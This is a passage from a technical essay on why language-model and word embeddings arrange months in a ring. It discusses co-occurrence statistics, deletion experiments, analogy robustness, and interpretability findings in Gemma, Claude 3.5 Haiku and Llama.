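If the embedding keeps only this pair, the inner products between months are $\lambda/(\lambda+12c)$ times their original values.

| Other seasonal words | Eigenvalue before deletion, in units of $c$ | Eigenvalue after | Inner products restored | Radius relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 8.5 | 42% | 64% |
| 100 | 56 | 55.4 | 82% | 91% |
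| 1,000 | 506 | 505.9 | 98% | 99% |

With ten other words, the ring is smaller but still perfectly regular. With 1,000, the embedding restores nearly everything the deletion removed, which would explain why the inner products in the real experiment resembled the erased counts.

In the example, the deletion also creates another pair of eigenvectors, which lie almost entirely on the months and have an eigenvalue of about $-6c$ when $n$ is large. If each word has a word vector and a context vector, with enough dimensions to include this pair, the dot product of any month's word vector with any month's context vector is zero, as the edited table requires.

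But a plot shows only the word vectors, where negative eigenvalues count as positive, so the additional pair makes the plotted ring larger. The claim that the ring must disappear at full dimension therefore depends on the simplifying assumption that $M^*$ has no negative eigenvalues. The edited table must have at least one, because January's diagonal entry is zero but its entries with other words are not. Karkada and colleagues claim only that the ring survives at moderate dimensions.

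The ring depends on the number of seasonal words, weighted by how seasonal they are. If word $i$ has seasonal amplitude $a_i$, its distance from the centre is proportional to $a_i$. The leading eigenvalue is the sum of $a_i^2/4$ over all words, so words without a season add nothing to it.

### Rebuilding the ring from a few words

Karkada and colleagues tested this last prediction with a small table built from the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with zeros for all pairs of months. This time they included "May" in the principal components. The months formed a ring in the correct order. They say this happens at "some embedding dimension" but don't say which, so it isn't clear how much the result depends on that choice.

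The months had no clear order when the helper words were the numbers "one" to "seventeen". That was more helpers than in one seasonal test, so how seasonal the words are matters more than how many there are. With the 100 most seasonal words, the reconstruction was very good.

They also varied the number of helpers, $H$, and measured the Procrustes error, the mismatch that remains between two sets of points after aligning them as closely as possible. They report that the error falls as $1/\sqrt H$, so four times as many helpers halve it. We would expect this if each helper provided an independent, noisy measurement of each month's place in the year, since the error of an average falls at this rate. Random words from the vocabulary also reduced the error, but more slowly than seasonal words, and the error stayed higher.

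### How they chose the seasonal words

To find seasonal words, Karkada and colleagues calculated an affinity between each word's embedding and that of each month. They treated the twelve affinities as arrows pointing in twelve directions, 30° apart in calendar order, and added them up:

$$z = \sum_{m=1}^{12} A_m\, e^{2\pi i m/12}.$$

Here $A_m$ is the word's affinity with month $m$. The length of $z$ is the seasonality score, and the angle of $z$ gives the season. A word whose affinity is 0.5 for December, January and February and zero for the other months scores 1.37. A word with equal affinity for all twelve months scores zero, because the arrows cancel. A word with equal affinity for June and December and none for the other months, as "solstice" might have, also scores zero, although it is clearly seasonal.

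This procedure is partly circular because it uses the months' embeddings and calendar order to choose the words that then recover that order. Karkada and colleagues don't specify whether the embeddings came from the intact table. If the embeddings did, the choice of words could also reflect the counts that the experiment erased. With 25,000 candidates, some words could also fit the calendar by chance. A useful control would score the words with the months in a shuffled order and check whether the best ten recover the shuffled order.

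The circularity would matter for a claim about how common suitable words are, but it matters less for a claim that they exist, because searching for them is a reasonable way to show that. The original experiment is stronger evidence because it used the whole vocabulary without selecting any words. The results for random helpers also don't depend on the scoring.

Neither test shows what kind of word preserves the ring. The 25,000 most common words in Wikipedia probably include abbreviations such as "Jan" and "Feb", whose co-occurrence counts with the full month names would preserve much of the erased information. Erasing those counts as well would be a stricter test of whether words like "ski" and "beach" are enough to preserve the ring.

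### Analogies that survive without their examples

Word analogies are similarly robust. The usual test subtracts the vector for "man" from that for "king", adds "woman", and checks whether the nearest word is "queen". Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, tested whether analogies depend on sentences that contain both words of a pair. For each relation, such as capital to country, they removed every sentence containing a matching pair, such as Lisbon and Portugal, and retrained word2vec on the rest of a 3-billion-word collection of web text.

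On a standard set of analogies, average accuracy fell from 51.9% to 43.7%. When they removed every sentence with any two words from the relation's vocabulary, it fell to 41.2%. The averages hide large differences:

| Relation | All sentences | Without matching pairs | Without any two words of the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalities (Greece, Greek) | 86.4% | 80.2% | 81.3% |
| Family (king, queen) | 91.1% | 85.0% | 69.8% |
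| World capitals | 49.4% | 31.3% | 30.1% |
| US cities and states | 14.1% | 7.7% | 8.6% |

Even for capitals, many wrong answers were close. In one example, the correct answer, Madrid, dropped to fifth, with Barcelona and Valencia at the top. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the embeddings mostly learn features of individual words, such as being a busy European city with government buildings, and that the relation follows from these features. Their experiment is stronger than the one with months in one respect, because they changed the text itself, not just a table of counts.

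Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, explain this result with a model in which each word has $d$ yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or plural. The model has one word for each combination of attributes, or $2^d$ words in total, and the attributes' eigenvalues grow in proportion to $2^d$. Deleting all pairs that differ only in gender changes one entry in each row of the matrix. Korchinski and colleagues bound the norm of this change by about $\sqrt{2^d}$. For $d = 8$, the bound is about 16, while the eigenvalues are of order 256.

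Setting the entries for matching pairs to zero in a PMI table from Wikipedia hardly changed analogy accuracy. In simulations, the analogies broke down at high embedding dimensions, where eigenvectors created by the deletion entered the embedding.

### Seasons alongside other attributes

Real words have both a season and many other properties, which could in principle distort the ring. Karkada and colleagues therefore combined the two models. Each word has one of $N$ times of year and $d$ attributes $a_1,\dots,a_d$, each equal to 1 or −1, so the vocabulary has $N2^d$ words. The ratio of actual to expected pairs for two words with attributes $a$ and $b$ is a seasonal factor times a factor for each attribute:

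$$\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j} = \big(1+\tilde K(t_i-t_j)\big)\prod_{r=1}^{d}(1+s_r a_r b_r).$$

The number $s_r$ is the strength of attribute $r$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Since $a_rb_r$ is always 1 or −1, each attribute adds a constant plus $\beta_r a_r b_r$, where

$$\beta_r = \tfrac12\log\frac{1+s_r}{1-s_r}.$$

The PMI table is therefore a seasonal table, plus one simple table for each attribute, plus a constant. The seasonal eigenvectors vary over the year and do not depend on the attributes. At frequency $k$ their eigenvalue is $2^d\mu_k$, where $\mu_k$ is the eigenvalue for $N$ words with only a season. The eigenvector for attribute $r$ is 1 for words that have the attribute and −1 for the others, whatever their season, and its eigenvalue is $N2^d\beta_r$. The seasonal and attribute eigenvectors are orthogonal because each seasonal wave sums to zero over the year.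 All mixed patterns have eigenvalue zero.

For example, four seasons and one attribute, singular or plural, give eight words. If the seasonal kernel is $0.3\cos\theta$ and $s = 0.5$, then $\beta = 0.55$. The singular words form a square with a radius of 0.55 at a height of 0.74 on a third axis, and the plural words form an identical square at −0.74. If we plot only the singular words, centering leaves just the square.

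The model assumes that the season affects co-occurrence in the same way whatever the other attributes are. Geography is an exception, because January is a summer month in Australia. If a tenth of the texts containing "beach" are about places in the southern hemisphere, where the seasons are reversed, the word's seasonal swing falls to 80% of its northern value. Hemisphere and season then interact, which creates mixed patterns with nonzero eigenvalues. The ring could survive as long as texts about one hemisphere dominate.

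The vocabulary must also have a similar mix of attributes in every season. If winter words were mostly plural, like "gloves" and "boots", and summer words mostly singular, the seasonal wave and the singular–plural axis would not be at right angles, and the principal components would combine them.

Missing words are less of a problem if they are missing at random. In a simulation with twelve attributes and added noise, Korchinski and colleagues kept only 15% of the 4,096 possible words, and analogies still worked very well. But that simulation didn't include seasons, and the gaps in a real vocabulary aren't random. For example, "ski" has no summer counterpart that is otherwise the same.

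## What a ring in a language model does and does not show

The theorems about rings apply to embeddings that give each word one fixed vector and reproduce a table of pair counts. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, also starts with one vector per word or word fragment, but each layer then changes that vector depending on the words before it. Nobody has proved that the resulting vectors still factorize $M^*$. Karkada and colleagues give one reason to expect the results to carry over in part, which is that earlier studies found that language models learn correlations between pairs of words before more complicated patterns. The other evidence that they carry over comes from experiments.

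### Months in Gemma 2 2B

Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B twelve prompts of the form "The month of the year is January". They recorded the model's state at the last word, a list of 2,304 numbers, after each of its 26 layers. They compared the states' principal components and inner products with those of their Wikipedia embeddings and with a theoretical curve whose decay length they had estimated from the Wikipedia counts. In all three cases, the months form a ring in calendar order and their inner products fall with cyclic distance.

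The theory has no parameters fitted to Gemma, whose training text isn't limited to Wikipedia, so its agreement with Gemma is a success. But the test isn't demanding, because very different decay lengths would give the same ring in the plot. They would change only the relative sizes of the circles, and a comparison by eye can't show how closely those sizes agree.

The prompt also indicates that the next word is a month, so the Gemma result applies only to months in sentences about months. Context can determine whether a pattern is visible. In the study of the night sky, for example, the sky positions almost vanished when the prompts were general.

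### What context does to "May"

When the prompt was only the name of a month, "May" stayed off the ring through all the layers, even though the capital letter rules out most uses of the verb. With the full prompt, the distortion faded from layer to layer.

Fixed pair counts can't explain this change, because "May" has the same row in the table in every prompt. Adding the vectors of the other words in the prompt wouldn't explain it either, because all twelve prompts begin with the same six words. This would move all twelve months by the same amount, and centering would remove the shift. The layers must therefore change "May" differently from the other months.

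Counts may still explain where "May" ends up. If the table had separate rows for the month and the verb, the month's row would probably resemble those of the neighbouring months. Filtering out the verb in text8 had much the same effect. The theory does not describe how the network uses the sentence to choose between the two meanings, and Karkada and colleagues list this among its limitations.

### Sinusoids without a special cause

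Coordinates that follow sines and cosines can arise simply because neighbouring months share something. Suppose we give each month a random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions, so that the twelve vectors are almost at right angles. We then add to each month the original vectors of its two calendar neighbours. The inner products for months 0, 1 and 2 steps apart are in the proportions 3, 2 and 1, and those for months 3 or more steps apart are 0. The table of inner products is therefore circulant, and the plane of the first two principal components contains an even ring with 55% of the centred variance.

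Researchers in other fields have repeatedly found circular patterns too. In 1954, the psychologist Louis Guttman used the term "circumplex" for a set of mental tests whose correlations follow a circular order. Along each row of the correlation table, the values fall and then rise again. This pattern can arise without a periodic process, because each test draws on some of the same abilities as its neighbours. For language models, this suggests checking the whole table of inner products, with the words in an order chosen beforehand, as well as a plot of two components.

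Geneticists faced a more consequential version of this problem when they interpreted gradients and waves on maps of the principal components of human genetic variation as traces of ancient migrations. John Novembre and Matthew Stephens showed in *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation* (2008) that similar patterns appear in simulated populations that only exchange migrants with their neighbours at a steady rate, so the maps alone were not evidence of any particular migration. The matching control for months is a simulation in which only neighbours are similar, like the random vectors above. Any feature of the real ring that also appears in the simulation needs no explanation beyond that similarity.

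In 2008, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes traced the horseshoes in maps of legislators to an exponential kernel. The order along a horseshoe is informative but its bend is not, so if two legislators are far apart along the curve, it is worth looking them up in the original table before concluding anything from how close they are in the plot.

Maxwell Shinn named the problem in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), where he proved that smooth data, such as recordings of brain activity over time, can have oscillating principal components even if nothing in the data oscillates. Data in which the same signal occurs with different delays can have them too. Ordinary cross-validation, which checks whether a pattern reappears in data held back from the analysis, doesn't identify these oscillations as artifacts, because the held-back data are just as smooth. For the same reason,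 finding rings in ten language models instead of one doesn't show that the sinusoids have a special cause.

A calendar ring is still informative, because the months are very unlikely to fall in the correct order by chance. It shows that neighbouring months have similar embeddings, including December and January. The sinusoidal shape of the coordinates adds almost no information beyond that.

### A perfect ring from an uneven table

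If counts are circulant, the embeddings form a ring. The reverse doesn't follow. Let $\theta_i$ be the angle of month $i$ on the calendar, with January at 0°, and let $d$ be the cyclic distance between months $i$ and $j$. Suppose their entry in the table is

$$M_{ij} = 1 - \frac{d}{6} + 0.3\cos\theta_i + 0.3\cos\theta_j.$$

The first two terms are circulant. The other two raise all the entries for winter months and lower those for summer months:

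| Steps apart | From January | From April towards January | From April towards July | From July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This table preserves only the cyclic order of the months. From every month, similarity falls at each step in both directions, but the amounts are very uneven. The entry for January and February is five times as large as the one for July and August, and April is much more similar to March than to May. Distance between months accounts for 49% of the variation in this table, compared with 87% for the real months in text8.

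Even so, the months form a perfect ring in the first two principal components, each 0.64 from the centre and 30° from the next, and these components contain 83% of the centred variance. Centring a table of inner products removes any term that is constant along each row or down each column, and both added terms are of this kind. They only shift the ring relative to the origin, and a centred plot doesn't show where the origin is.

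This gap affects the evidence from Gemma more than the evidence from Wikipedia. For the Wikipedia counts, Karkada and colleagues plotted the table itself, with the spread at each distance, so such a departure would have been visible. For the months in Gemma, they show the centred inner products. As they point out, centering a circulant table only subtracts a constant, but if the table weren't circulant, centering could hide that. Plotting the uncentred inner products would show whether it is.

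The plane of the first two components also does not show irregularities in the smaller circles. A ring in that plane is therefore good evidence of cyclic order, but weak evidence that similarity depends only on distance.

### Similarity that comes from a task

Even a perfectly circulant table inside a language model need not come from word counts. A network could develop the same pattern because it has to distinguish nearby values or calculate with them. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) made the best case for this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, using a quantity that has no word of its own.

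Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width. The model receives text as word fragments of varying length, with no information about their width. To predict a break, it has to track the number of characters in the current line, the line width, and whether the next word will fit. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the model's state after an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150.

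Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among the 150 averages, which form a twisting curve. The model uses this curve. Deleting the six-dimensional subspace made predictions much worse only where the next item was a line break. Replacing the average state for one count with the average for another changed whether the model broke the line.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the twists with the same mathematics as the ring of months, but they start by supposing an ideal arrangement in which each count's vector is similar to those of its close neighbours and at right angles to all others. On a cycle, the table of similarities is then circulant with a narrow peak, and reproducing it fully takes about as many dimensions as there are counts. The best approximation with few dimensions keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and these are slow Fourier modes.

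For a very narrow peak, the slow modes have almost equal eigenvalues. If we keep the constant and the first two pairs, the similarity of two points separated by an angle $\theta$ is proportional to

$$1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta.$$

This equals 5 at 0°, falls to 0 at 72° and −1.25 at about 104°, then rises to 1 at 180°. In the ideal table, every value except the one at 0° would be zero. Points on opposite sides of the cycle are therefore more similar than points 104° apart. Gurnee and colleagues call this rebound "ringing", and they found it in the similarities between character counts. In three dimensions, it appears as ripples in the curve.

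The bends also let the curve keep neighbouring counts apart while their vectors stay similar in length. If all 150 counts lay on a straight line from the origin, separating them would require some vectors to be far longer than others. The bends also make it easier to compare character counts with line widths. One attention head, a component that lets the model look up information from earlier words, rotates the curve for character counts until each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The cosine between matching points on the two curves is at most about 0.25 before the rotation and close to 1 afterwards, so the head responds strongly when the line is nearly full.

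Fourier modes are particularly well suited to shifting values, because a rotation can slide the curve they form along itself, which most other equally bent curves don't allow. The need to compare or shift values could therefore favour embeddings whose similarity depends only on the distance between values, even if the word counts had no symmetry.

The theory fits the model well but not perfectly. Fourier modes explain at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which by definition explain the most possible. Part of the shortfall comes from the larger counts, which the model distinguishes less sharply. The character count also has a beginning and an end, whereas the calculation assumes a cycle.

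No word means "42 characters into the line", so $M^*$ has no row for that count. Extending the theory of word counts to treat position in the line as a latent variable, like the time of year, would hardly explain a curve in six dimensions. The time of year affects many words, but position in the line mostly affects a single symbol, the line break. Fourier-like curves can therefore arise in a language model without suitable word counts.

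For months, the two explanations are harder to separate. A model that predicts the words after "January" can treat it much like "February" to the extent that similar words follow both. The distinctions the model has to make therefore depend on the same statistics that appear in $M^*$. The explanations differ only if the model needs the ring for something beyond those statistics, and calendar arithmetic is the obvious candidate.

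### How Llama adds months

A model could use a ring to answer "What month is six months after August?" by starting at August and turning 180°. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested whether Llama 3.1 8B does this. For offsets of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of 24-hour clock questions.

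The researchers found the month ring at the word "August" in many successive layers. Llama combines the two inputs in layer 18, at the last word of the prompt, but they found no ring there. A ring for the answer appeared reliably only later, in layers 22 to 25.

In layer 18, the model performs ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, the eighth month, it calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues checked this by copying part of the model's state from one prompt to another. Copying from "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February" about as often as it answers such questions correctly without the copying. Copying from the month question into an addition problem produced 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases.

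"Three" and "fifteen" both lead to March, but the copied states produced different numbers, so the mechanism distinguishes even questions with the same answer. For some questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied state still contained the correct sum, 30. The model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

The model does use circles for the addition, but they represent numbers and have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, not 12. Just 28 artificial neurons, about 0.2% of those in the relevant part of layer 18, carry out most of the computation for all the tasks. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that part of the layer reduced it only to 86%.

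This is strong evidence against the idea that Llama has a month ring because it adds months by rotation. The ring still matters, because moving the state at the month word to another place on the ring changed the answer in experiments by Engels and colleagues. Both results make sense if later layers use the ring to identify the month, then convert it to a number before adding. Word counts give a reason for the points to form a ring, but arithmetic doesn't, since twelve arbitrary points could identify the months just as well.

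Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so another model could still rotate the ring. They also studied only one kind of question. They didn't test backward steps ("four months before July") or the distance between two months, and they didn't work out how the model turns 14 into February.

### Do long contexts leave enough co-occurrence?

Another objection is that co-occurrence may not shape a transformer at all. Word2vec learns from pairs of words, and even rare pairs recur in a large corpus, whereas a language model predicts the next word from everything before it. With a vocabulary of 25,000 words, there are 625 million possible pairs but about $10^{22}$ possible sequences of five words. Almost every long context occurs only once, with a single next word, so two contexts have no next-word counts in common that could make them similar.

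Language models represent "red" as closer to "blue" than to "circle". This is puzzling because a theory called neural collapse predicts that, when every input has its own correct answer, training pushes all the representations equally far apart, whatever the inputs have in common. *Beyond Co-occurence* (2026) examines a controlled case in which inputs share hidden attributes but each has a different answer. Inputs with shared attributes clustered early in training, even though the answers didn't reward clustering. With enough capacity and training time, the clusters disappeared and the representations became equally far apart.

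The objection shows that similarity can come from what inputs share and from how training proceeds, as well as from shared continuations. But pairs of words still recur in a language model's training data, even when each full context is unique. A transformer uses the same weights for every context, so all the sentences that mention "January" adjust the same starting vector. The gradual disappearance also required a model with enough capacity and training time to fit every example separately, and it's unclear how close a large language model comes to that. If the ring of months were temporary in the same way, it should shrink late in training, which one could check by comparing copies of a model saved at different stages.

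### Observations that could separate the explanations

Copies of a model saved during training would also help show whether word counts or arithmetic shape the ring. If counts produce it, the ring should appear early, before the model can answer calendar questions. GPT-2 already provides some evidence for this, since it has the ring but can answer almost none of these questions. If arithmetic shapes the ring, the ring's proportions should change as the model gets better at arithmetic.

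Layers can be compared in a similar way. Gurnee and colleagues found that over the first four layers, as the model's estimate improved, the similarity between character counts became more sharply peaked and the ringing grew stronger. A fixed table of co-occurrence counts predicts the same proportions for the circles in every layer. Measuring the ratio of the first two radii for months in each layer of Gemma would show whether the ratio stays constant and whether it matches the ratio from a corpus.

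The similarity of very close values offers another test. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* assumes that, for nearby values, cosine similarity is a smooth function $g$ of the squared distance $d^2$ between them. For vectors of length one, the squared distance between two representations is then

$$2 - 2g(d^2) \approx -2g'(0)\,d^2.$$

The distance between the representations of two nearby values is therefore proportional to $d$, and adding up many small steps gives lengths along the curve that match distances in the concept. In a text-embedding model from OpenAI, the distance along the loop between two dates of the year had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between them.

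The exponential kernel breaks the assumption because it has a sharp corner at zero, which makes the squared distance between nearby points proportional to $d$ rather than $d^2$. Dates two days apart would be 1.41 times as far apart as consecutive dates, compared with twice as far for a smooth kernel. The published measurements don't distinguish the two kernels, because they used only the first few components, and dropping the fast waves smooths out any corner. In the full space, features specific to each date would also lower the ratio, so a value near 1.41 wouldn't prove that the kernel is exponential. The kernel's shape alone also wouldn't show whether it came from text.

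To test the cause, we would have to change the training text. We could train two transformers on corpora in which co-occurrence falls off at different rates, one with a decay length of six months and the other with the contribution to the kernel halving with each extra month. The theory for word embeddings predicts that the first circle's radius is 1.86 times the second's in the model with the six-month decay length, and 1.40 times in the other. If both corpora contain the same calendar questions, an explanation based on arithmetic would not account for this difference.

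Editing a corpus would have to change the rest of the seasonal vocabulary as well as the sentences that mention two months, because the ring survived when Karkada and colleagues deleted all the month–month counts. Artificial text would be easier to control. One could draw a time of year for each passage, choose words according to a known seasonal curve, and vary that curve between corpora.

Nobody appears to have retrained a transformer on edited text and checked for rings. In the closest experiment, Chiang and colleagues retrained word2vec on edited text, but they measured analogies.
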